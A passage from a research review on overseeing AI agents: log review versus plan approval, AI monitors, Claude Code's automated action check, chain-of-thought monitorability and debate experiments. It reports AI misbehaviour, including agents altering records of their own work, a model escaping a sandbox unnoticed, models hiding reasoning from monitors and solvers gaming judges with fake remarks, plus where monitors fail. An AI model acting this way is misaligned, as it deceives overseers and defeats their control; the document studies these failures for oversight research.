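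People who looked only at the output were right in one of ten sessions. One participant accepted a faulty screening because three CVs had gone in and three entries had come out. Those who compared different sources, such as the instructions and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Participants chose their own way of reviewing, though, so the more careful people may have done better anyway. Every run also contained an error, so a participant who distrusted everything would have scored 100 percent. The graph may have made people more suspicious as well as better at spotting errors.

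Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, did measure false alarms. They asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a function's output. The programmers rejected 49 percent of the incorrect assertions but also 26 percent of the correct ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain English explanations did not help overall, and poor ones made people more confident than no explanation did.

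Feedback may help reviewers more than explanation does. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how their work had turned out, and the share of silent defects participants resolved rose from 28 to 51 percent. People didn't check more often in the second half, but more of their checks exposed the defect, and they interpreted the results better. Practice could account for some of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group included only six people, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

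### Tying an agent's claims to evidence

Reading the log carefully doesn't help when the log is wrong. In the one failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant read the log and believed it. A reviewer has to compare the agent's claim with the cart to catch that error.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a program that prepares such comparisons. It sorts the record of an agent's work into units. Each unit links a request to the action the agent took and its response, with references to the original record. For code, the units link conditions, operations and results. An AI model then reads the organised evidence and picks out decisions that the user should verify. All eight reviewers tested were AI models, and humans only checked the reference answers.

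In most comparisons, models did better with the organised evidence than with the raw material. In one experiment, the researchers planted software changes that the existing tests did not detect, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating them rose from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1. A separate experiment with three models included cases that did not need the user's attention. Detection improved in all nine comparisons, and false alarms fell in eight. On real coding sessions, GLM-5.3 flagged 54 percent of the cases that deserved attention, up from 46 percent, and its false alarm rate fell from 36 to 16 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94 percent but also raised false alarms in 84 percent of the harmless cases, which would soon exhaust the shop owner.

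Sun and colleagues also ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex on five selected research tasks, once each with and without the evidence tool. In one task, Codex without the tool reported that its checks of an outside service had passed, but they had passed because the software reused a stored response and never contacted the service. With the tool, Codex discovered this and told the user that the live connection remained unverified. So few runs on selected tasks can illustrate how the tool works but can't show how often it helps.

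The models' failures resemble those of the people who exposed a defect but misread the result. In every failure that the researchers traced on the real coding sessions, the model's input included the relevant evidence. The same was true of roughly 70 to 80 percent of failures in the two tests on code. Organising evidence therefore solves only part of the problem, and people who read the same evidence might gain mainly speed and confidence, as they did with *HANSEL*.

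### The same fault as a plan and as a result

| Experiment | Faulty results handled correctly | Correct results handled wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 54% with either interface | 8% with the plain log, 0% with the new interface |
| *HANSEL* | 61% without the tool, 68% with it | 11% without the tool, 4% with it |
| *From Review to Reuse* | 30% with chat, 65% with the graph | Not measured |
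| Dissanayake and colleagues | 39% | Not reported |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 49% | 26% |

The owner's assumed 60 percent is near the upper end of this range. If she caught 39 percent of bad refunds in the log and 13.6 percent at the prompt, the veto would prevent more harm only if the shop could recover more than about 35 percent of it, up from 23 percent. This comparison is shaky because the two rates come from different people looking for different faults. Faulty results were also far more common in these experiments than bad refunds are in the shop, which probably made them easier to catch.

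A better experiment would show some people a fault in a plan and others the same fault in the finished work. The studies here rarely do anything like that. In the plan experiment by He and colleagues, the same people judged both the plan and the outcome of each task, but many of the faults arose only during execution. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) comes closer in one respect. Its researchers planted faults, such as a missing or illogical step, in AI-written plans for writing tasks, and gave participants each plan with the matching draft. Because participants saw both, the study can't show whether they noticed a fault in the plan or in the draft.

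Each participant could instead review some faults as plans and others as results, with the assignment reversed for half of the group so that nobody saw the same fault twice. The experiment would also need to include sound plans and correct results to measure false alarms. It could still compare only faults that exist at both stages, such as the family's state of residence. That excludes the guessed youth price, which didn't exist until the agent was at work.

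## Experiments with AI models as monitors

An AI model starts each session without memory of the last, so unlike a person, it can judge a fault afresh in the finished work after seeing it in the plan. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this to compare two roles on the same failed runs. Thirteen models diagnosed the failures afterwards, and five watched the runs live, with one chance to replace an action before it took effect. Of the four models that did both, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol repaired far fewer failures live than afterwards, while the other three showed no reliable difference.

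### Replaying a failed run from the middle

The runs come from a simulated online retailer, where agents did much the same work as the refund shop's agent. In one type of task, a customer asked for compensation for late deliveries. The agent had to find the current policy among outdated ones, notice a memo that had moved some of the promised dates, and apply a yearly cap. A program then compared the final state of the shop with the correct one, down to the cent.

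Canale and Soulis kept only stable failures, in which the agent failed at least two of three attempts and rarely recovered when restarted. That left 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps.

To diagnose a failure, a model names one step and a different action for the agent to have taken there. The program rebuilds the shop as it was just before that step and checks that every earlier action produces the same response as before. It carries out the replacement action, and the original agent continues alone from there. The program does this five times, then five more times with the agent's original action, which is called the placebo replay. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate in the placebo replay, in percentage points.

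As a placebo, the program restarted agents at a random step and changed nothing else, and they succeeded 27.7 percent of the time. Without this comparison, a model would get credit for successes that were due to luck.

One late-delivery run shows how much the choice of step matters. The only fault in the final state was a missing or incomplete email to the customer. When seven models replaced the email, the agent succeeded in five of five attempts, compared with one of five in the placebo replay, for a score of 80. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the refund amount one step earlier, and the agent failed all five times. It had succeeded in three of five attempts when the program left the refund unchanged, so the score was −60.

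The program removes or shortens free text, so a model can't use it to pass instructions to the agent. The replacement therefore has to work through its effect on the shop.

### The same models afterwards and live

To test diagnosis afterwards, Canale and Soulis gave the model the whole run, told it the run had failed and let it change any step. The live monitor read the run as it unfolded. Before every refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or declaration that the task was finished, it could allow the action or replace it. It could step in only once per run and was not told how the run ended. The researchers also included 25 successful runs to measure false alarms.

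| Model | Score afterwards | Score live | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 (−23 to −5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 (−14 to 6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 (−10 to 7) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 3.2 (−8 to 14) |

Sol's drop remains significant after correcting for four comparisons (p = 0.010). The intervals for the other three are wide enough to include a sizeable gap, so they don't show that the two roles are equally hard.

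Sol stepped in on all 62 failing runs and on only three of the 25 successful ones, so overlooked trouble doesn't explain why it did worse live. The other monitors also stepped in on nearly every failing run, and only GPT-6 Luna raised many false alarms (eight of 25). These results are much better than those of the people who reviewed finished work, but a monitor is counted as catching a failing run if it stepped in at any point, even if it flagged something other than the cause of the failure.

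Sol seems to have done worse because it intervened too early. In 81 percent of its live interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read a document or an order, compared with 41 to 48 percent for the other monitors. In 40 percent of the runs, it intervened before the step it named in its own diagnosis. An agent that has just read the right policy can still repeat its mistake when it has to apply the policy later. The air traffic controllers studied by Dekker and Woods had a similar problem, since intervening early meant acting on little evidence. The limit of one intervention probably exaggerates the penalty for being early, because a real monitor could intervene again.

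The narrower choice of actions explains little of the gap. In about 90 percent of its valid diagnoses, Sol named a step that it could also have changed live, and those diagnoses scored 48.2 on average.

Canale and Soulis also considered whether the monitors were just recognising weak agents by their style, because the strongest agent had produced 18 of the 25 successes and none of the failures. They added six more successes by weaker agents. The monitors raised false alarms on 8 percent of the weaker agents' successes and 18 percent of the strongest agent's, whereas a bias against weak agents would have produced the opposite pattern.

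### Knowing the outcome and rewinding the world

The diagnosing AI had two advantages that the shop owner lacks when she opens her log in the evening. Somebody had already told it that the run had failed, and the program could restore the world to its earlier state. In terms of the earlier model, detecting the failure took no effort and r was 1.

If we use repair points as a crude measure of prevented harm, a live check by Sol would prevent at least as much harm as a later diagnosis if the shop could recover no more than 68 percent of the harm (30.6/45.2). For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the break-even point is 97 percent. Someone also has to notice a failure before it can be diagnosed. If the owner noticed 60 percent of failed runs, Sol's diagnoses would average about 27 points even if all the harm could be undone, compared with 30.6 for its live checks.

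Another result gives a rough idea of how a late check performs without the rewind. When Canale and Soulis forced Sol to change the last step, so that every earlier refund and email stood, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1, about the same as its live score. Sol still had the information that the run had failed.

These results come from one simulated retailer and from small agents making honest mistakes. One of those agents, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. It was also one of the two best live monitors, scoring 43.5 on the failing runs, so monitoring an agent built on the same model didn't stop it from catching errors. It may have compensated by reasoning longer, as it produced about 8,700 tokens (pieces of words) per decision, compared with about 1,000 for Sol. Someone choosing a monitor by its diagnoses would have preferred Sol to some models that did better live.

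### How Claude Code's automated check decides

The monitors in *ReplayRCA* read everything the agent had done. The automated check in Claude Code receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, such as the commands it wants to run. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they might lead the check to approve something it otherwise wouldn't, and the results of earlier actions because they might include hostile instructions from a web page.

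The drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the check can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it. But when Anthropic added the explanations and results, the check performed worse on a set of overeager actions, which serve the user's goal but go beyond what the user allowed. When given only the actions, it missed the fewest but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

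Many actions never reach the check. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, because users can review those edits through version control and restore earlier versions. Users can therefore veto easily undone work afterwards, while software must approve most other actions in advance. Applying the condition rv > a would give the same division.

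Actions that reach the check go through one or two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no without written reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage looks at the same information, reasons about it and may overrule the first.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 actions from real use by Anthropic staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
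| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 simulated data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but misses some overeager actions that the first stage would stop. Suppose that ten of every 10,000 actions are overeager. The first stage alone would stop about nine of them and block 850 harmless actions, while both stages together would stop about eight and block 40 harmless ones. Missing one more overeager action in ten matters, but with 850 false alarms users would probably switch the check off.

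The 17 percent miss rate is the figure closest to ordinary use, but it is also the least precise. It is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. A human approver has an advantage here that the check wouldn't gain by getting better at reading commands, because the user knows what she meant and the check can only infer it from what she wrote.

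After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the refusal. A false alarm therefore usually means the agent has to try once more. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is there. The limit matters because agents may look for other unsafe ways to proceed, as they did in the τ-bench study.

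Outside testers have also measured the check with inputs that they designed to defeat it. On tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic revised the check. On the part of the test set that Anthropic never saw, the revised check caught about half of what it had missed before and missed about 2 percent of what it had caught. Much of the improvement came from telling the check more about its surroundings, such as whether a destination for code was public or private. A check can therefore benefit from more information than the original design gave it, though the facts added here were ones that the agent could not slant with its own account.

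Another company, Trajectory Labs, recorded no successes in 720 attempts against Claude models with the check switched on. But this test is weak evidence of what the check adds, because the average success rate against the latest Claude models without it was only 0.09 percent, which would produce less than one success in 720 attempts on average. The 89 percent detection rate in the experiment with 1,053 testers is more informative about the check.

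### Rules that need no judgement

A program with fixed rules can make some of these checks without an AI model. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) argues that such a check should come before the action because later review often misses silent defects.

Althoubi's program caught 95.8 percent of invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10 percent of valid ones. Its two simplest checks, for malformed commands and programs that don't exist, caught half of the errors with no false alarms. These results are weak evidence of how well the program catches silent defects, though, because the computer would have rejected many of the invalid commands with an error message anyway.

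The results for file edits support the argument better. When an edit referred to line numbers and the file had since shifted by one line, the edit changed the wrong place without raising an error in 99.1 percent of cases. When the edit quoted the exact text to be replaced, it failed visibly. For the shop, an instruction to refund the third order in the list could pay the wrong customer if a new order had just arrived. An instruction with both the order number and the customer's name would fail if the two didn't match. Such a rule takes almost no effort to apply and doesn't become less reliable with repeated use, but it can't establish whether the customer deserves a refund.

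### Judging research proposals

Approving a plan often means predicting whether a whole piece of work will be worthwhile, which is harder than judging a single refund or command. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on this kind of judgment using proposals for AI safety research. A model read two proposals, chose the better one, and was scored on how often its choice matched an experienced researcher's.

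The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77 percent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models at agentic tasks. The lowest scores were around 41 percent, but each model's margin of error was about plus or minus ten points, so a score slightly below 50 percent could still result from guessing. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with humans. Fable 5 already agreed on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

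The 77 percent figure overstates how good human forecasters are. Baig and colleagues had ten researchers score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time across all levels of confidence. The 77 percent applies only to the clearest cases, because Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident after a discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. It is also an indirect estimate, because often no second researcher had scored both proposals, and the calculation had to combine scores from different people. Where a second researcher had scored both, agreement was 83 percent, but there were only 50 such pairs.

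A more basic limit of these scores is that nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels record only which research the experts expected to succeed. A model that disagreed with the experts may sometimes have been right. *ReplayRCA* shows that agreement and success can differ. GPT-6 Astra picked the step that most other models chose in 87 percent of the failures, the highest share of any model, but it ranked only eighth at repairing them.

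Some of the models' weaknesses look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48 to 60 percent, but no other model improved in both versions of the test.

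*TASTE* doesn't include a comparison in which the same models judge the finished research, so it can't show that judging afterwards would be easier. It does give a reason not to let a model approve open-ended plans on its own, even if it is good at spotting a wrong refund.

### Reading a plan before the act

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. An overseer can read this text before anything has happened, and it can be as specific as the action itself. Suppose the refund agent writes that the photograph of the kettle looks like one from an earlier claim, but that paying is quicker than asking. The payment would look like any other, so only a monitor that read the reasoning would have grounds to hold it.

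*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, recommended investing in monitoring models' reasoning because it can reveal an intention to misbehave. It also warned that this method misses some misbehaviour and may not remain possible. Claude Code's check ignores the model's reasoning because it could mislead the check, but Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary. Monitoring reasoning can catch a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action, and checking actions can catch a harmful action when the model has concealed its reasoning.

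Monitoring a model's reasoning works best when the model has to write down its plan and can't easily control what it writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, says both conditions are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

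AISI tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported in September that safety researchers had already raised the concern that Astra reasoned less in visible text. If the ability carries over from mathematics to planning, an agent could work out a fairly complicated plan without leaving any of it for a monitor to read.

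Models are also getting better at controlling their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that the leading models had little such control. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when explicitly told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that there are no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they had been told that a monitor was watching.

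The trend probably won't reverse by itself. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, links better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to the ability to reason without written text. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Developers do all of these things to make models more capable. The study treats both abilities as imperfect indicators of how hard a model is to monitor, but predicts that monitoring will get harder as models improve.

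If models' reasoning becomes less informative, monitors have to rely more on actions. AISI tested a monitor of that kind by instructing models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can access. With the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so it failed mainly where a short, ordinary-looking sequence of actions was enough.

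Vetoing afterwards depends on an accurate log, but OpenAI reported that Astra-based agents had tried to alter the records of their own work. In those cases the agents wrote openly about it in their reasoning, so a monitor reading that reasoning could have protected the log.

Developers' decisions can also weaken this evidence, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that they consider this effect. Training an agent on an overseer's refusals could have it. The owner prevents one bad payment when she stops a refund because of what the agent wrote, but if developers then train the agent on her refusals, it may learn to make the same payment without writing down the reason.

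## Debate experiments

A monitor has to find an agent's mistakes by itself, which gets harder as agents write out less of their reasoning. Debate gives a second model a reason to find the mistakes and show them to the judge. In experiments, debate helped mainly when the debaters could see or work out something that the judge couldn't. Nearly all the evidence is about finished answers, though, so it is a poor guide to whether debate would help the shop owner approve a plan.

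### Two models and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two copies of a model see the same question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum (one copy gains whatever the other loses), so training pushes both towards arguments that win. After training, the model can answer questions without debating. In the original proposal the two copies may give the same answer, but most experimenters assign them opposite ones.

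The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose one model recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first model points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The traveller might not have thought of the passport but can easily check it once the model mentions it.

Debate can also shrink a question that is too big to check. Suppose an agent reports the total of the shop's last 1,024 refunds, and its opponent says the total is wrong. The agent has to give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the opponent picks the half that contains the error. After ten steps, one refund is left, which the owner checks against her bank statement. Irving and colleagues make the same argument with a count of prime numbers. They prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle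 any problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes working out who wins a long board game under perfect play, while a judge who checks a single answer can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to verify. They treat the proof as an analogy, since real debaters are imperfect and people are not algorithms.

"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment that used no language. The judge was a program that saw six pixels of a fixed image and had to identify the handwritten digit in it, which was already known. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the time.

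### A bug in code and a planned migration

How easily a critic can demonstrate a flaw depends on what the debate is about. Suppose the shop's agent has written a function that should accept returns through the 30th day after delivery, and a critic says it refuses them on day 30. The owner can confirm this by running the function with that date, so she doesn't need to trust the critic or understand the code.

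Suppose the agent plans to move the customer records to a new database on Sunday night, and the critic claims that the move will lose data. If the reason is that the new database cuts delivery notes off at 200 characters, the owner can look up the limit and the longest note today, so this is as easy to settle as the bug. But the critic might instead say that the copy will miss orders that arrive while it is running. The agent replies that hardly anyone orders at three in the morning and that the copying program will try again. Neither can show her evidence, so she has to estimate how likely an order is to arrive at the wrong moment.

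Irving and colleagues considered agents that act, and proposed holding one debate per action during training. They also saw a difficulty with forecasts, which they left unsolved. Halving a dispute works if each step follows from the last with certainty, but if chance is involved, a dishonest debater can tell a story in which every step is plausible but the whole is very unlikely. For example, ten independent mishaps that each have a one-in-five chance will all happen about once in ten million times. The opponent can answer with another plausible story, but a dishonest opponent could use the same tactic against a good forecast. For the migration, rehearsing on a copy of the database would avoid much of this problem, because the debate would then be about a result rather than a forecast.

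### What the judge cannot see

The best early results came from experiments in which judges lacked information that the debaters had. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model. The judges again assessed finished answers to questions with known correct answers.

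| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a simulated judge preferred. This made model judges more accurate in debate, because it helped the side with the right answer more than the other side, but less accurate in consultancy. These results are good evidence for the theory, at least where a debater can produce a genuine quotation.

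However, much of the benefit may have come from the quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested tasks in which the judge had the same information as the debaters, and found that debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. The questions had known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. An owner who can open the same log as the debaters is more like these judges than like a judge who hasn't read the story.

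In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, and a second model decided whether the solution was right and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged the solution, which the researchers could check automatically. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did better with debate than when it heard only from the first model, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs right and wrong solutions equally. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings.

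In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. A critic might supply an input on which the program failed, as in the example of day 30. With a critic, these judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less once they had a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge and the judge checks what it says, but it is sensible to test for both conditions before paying for a critic. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so the owner might need only one good objection.

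### Judges who start out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about little-known technologies such as mirror life. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among those who read a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among those who questioned an adviser.

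The title claims more than these numbers justify. Guessing would give 50 percent, so judges who started at 41.3 percent would also have improved by flipping a coin. The percentages imply that 92 people judged a debate in the main condition, too few for a final accuracy of 57.6 percent to be clearly better than chance. The results looked more promising when Carro and colleagues combined the individual judgements into group votes weighted by confidence, and accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

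Model judges had mixed results on the same statements. With no false belief planted in them, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 percent. Weak model judges can still do better than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent accuracy after debates about COVID-19 claims, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges. Both studies used factual claims that the researchers already knew to be true or false.

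### Debates about what an agent did

*No One Monitor Fits All*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, comes closest to the shop owner's log because its judges assessed what agents had done, rather than a plan or an action awaiting approval. It compared direct monitoring by a single model with interrogation and debate, across five monitor models, five strategies and two types of task.

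The best strategy on average was "blind" debate, in which the judge reads the debaters' arguments but not the record of the agent's work. For GPT-4o, blind debate added 31 percentage points to the chance of ranking a misbehaving run as more suspicious than a harmless one. Direct monitoring was enough for GPT-5, and weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini gained less from any strategy. Debate may therefore help most when a monitor can follow the arguments but can't find the problem unaided.

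A judge can do better without the record because, on tasks where agents had exploited flaws in their grading, the agents' own reasoning could mislead the judge. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from Claude Code's automated check for the same reason. But a judge without the record can't check the debaters' claims against it, and such checking made critics useful in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues. An owner could try both approaches by reading the arguments first and then opening only the disputed log entries.

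### Training by debate

Debate was meant for training, but researchers have only recently tested it that way with capable models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems when its only reward for correctness came from the verdict of a weaker model acting as judge. The judge usually sees only the solution, but in debate the model being trained also plays a critic, who argues that the solution is wrong and earns whatever reward the solver loses. The judge assessed finished answers, and the researchers, who knew the correct answers, used them only to measure progress.

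Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell while the reward kept rising, because the solver had learned to fool the judge, often by inserting fake remarks from the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, since developers who lack the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

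The critic also learned to fool the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it got more reward by attacking them.

Wells and colleagues found the same problem with smaller models, also on finished mathematics answers. According to their *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, solutions improved during training even though the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree at first and then attack the solution in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Such a critic may be acceptable if developers only want a better solver, but it would be a bad adviser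 for an owner with a veto because it would object to every refund.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates training by generating many solutions and favouring those that the judge scores highest. On code and formal proofs, this selection reduced accuracy, and adding a critic restored most of it. Selecting the critic's most effective arguments as well made no clear difference. In early tests by Kenton and colleagues, however, an untrained critic was no better than none. The results may conflict because their solver had a whole training run in which to learn how to beat a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main analysis and suspects that it applied too little pressure to see a benefit. These questions, too, had finished answers that the researchers could check.

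### Persuasive debaters who are wrong

Training models to convince people sounds a lot like training them to deceive, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that an opponent gains by exposing every deception, but this works only if the judge recognises the exposure. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story with a known solution. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was right or wrong.

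Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. Human judges did little better than guessing overall. They were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. That difference is hard to interpret because the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the first two may have been easier.

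A single persuasive model with no opponent is a worse danger. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models argued with people for true or false answers. When people were unsure, the false arguments worked as well as the true ones. True arguments also had a smaller advantage over false ones when a model made them than when a person did. Because no opponent challenged the model, these results are as much a reason to use debate as a reason to be cautious about it.

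Several remedies look plausible. Irving and colleagues suggested majority votes, and the results of group voting in the experiment by Carro and colleagues support this. Another remedy, which would be easy to test, is to ask judges to check the evidence for each claim. In the detective study, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Nobody had told them to focus on it, though, so the difference may arise because careful readers both look for evidence and judge better. Neither remedy would help if the debaters cooperated to deceive the judge, a possibility that *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) raises. Zero-sum rewards are the main protection against such cooperation.

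### Arguments too long to check

Suppose two models disagree about a proof thousands of pages long. Irving and colleagues would have one of them name the first false step, so that the judge has to check only that step. They say they don't know whether people can reliably check a step full of unfamiliar terms. The method also needs an opponent that can find the false step, and a model may have good reason to think a conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) designed a form of debate to reduce this problem, but their work is theoretical.

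Judging by the holiday and refund examples, short debates should work best when the whole disagreement depends on one fact. But a decision about a plan often depends on many weak considerations, so no single fact can settle it. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack only overconfidence, but they warn that people find arguments about probability hard to judge.

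### Questions without a known answer

Almost all of these experiments used questions with known answers so that researchers could score the judges, but debate would be most useful where no such answers exist. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions, such as conflicts between moral norms, and found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. This would be reassuring if the models' beliefs were right, but the experiment couldn't show whether they were. Irving and colleagues argue that a debater should be able to win by showing that a question can't be settled, and that an honest admission of ignorance does no harm. Arcadia Alignment defends starting with checkable tasks, arguing that if debate fails on those, it is unlikely to work on vaguer ones.

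Plans are an intermediate case, since their outcomes are unknown only until they run. On Monday morning the owner will know whether the migration lost any orders. If she stops it because of the debate, she may never find out. A judge who rewards the debaters on Sunday, before the outcome is known, is giving foresight feedback. Wells and colleagues hope to use debate for open-ended research, where outcomes may take months to learn. Models judged proposals for this kind of research poorly in *TASTE*.

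### Debating the plan or the result

None of these experiments had judges decide on a plan before it ran, and none compared debate over plans with debate over results. In one suitable experiment, an agent would write 200 plans for migrating the shop's database, and the researchers would run each plan on a copy to see whether it lost data. Some judges would read a plan before it ran, while others would inspect the migrated database without being told whether data was missing. Half of each group would read a debate, and the other half would read an explanation of the same length from the agent alone, to show whether any difference came from the opponent.

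The researchers would record detection rates and false alarms in all four conditions. They would need to compare how much debate helps the owner judge plans and results, because the choice between approval and veto depends on which it helps more. If debate raised the owner's detection rate from 30 to 45 percent for plans and from 60 to 70 percent for results, a veto would need to recover 64 percent of the harm to do as well as approval, up from 50 percent without debate.

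The researchers should run each plan several times, because a plan that loses an order in one run out of five can't simply be labelled safe or faulty. They should also separate faults that the owner could confirm beforehand, such as the limit on delivery notes, from faults that depend on chance. If Irving and colleagues are right about forecasts, debate should help much more with plans that have the first kind of fault than with those that have the second.

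## Training experiments that rate behaviour before or after its consequences

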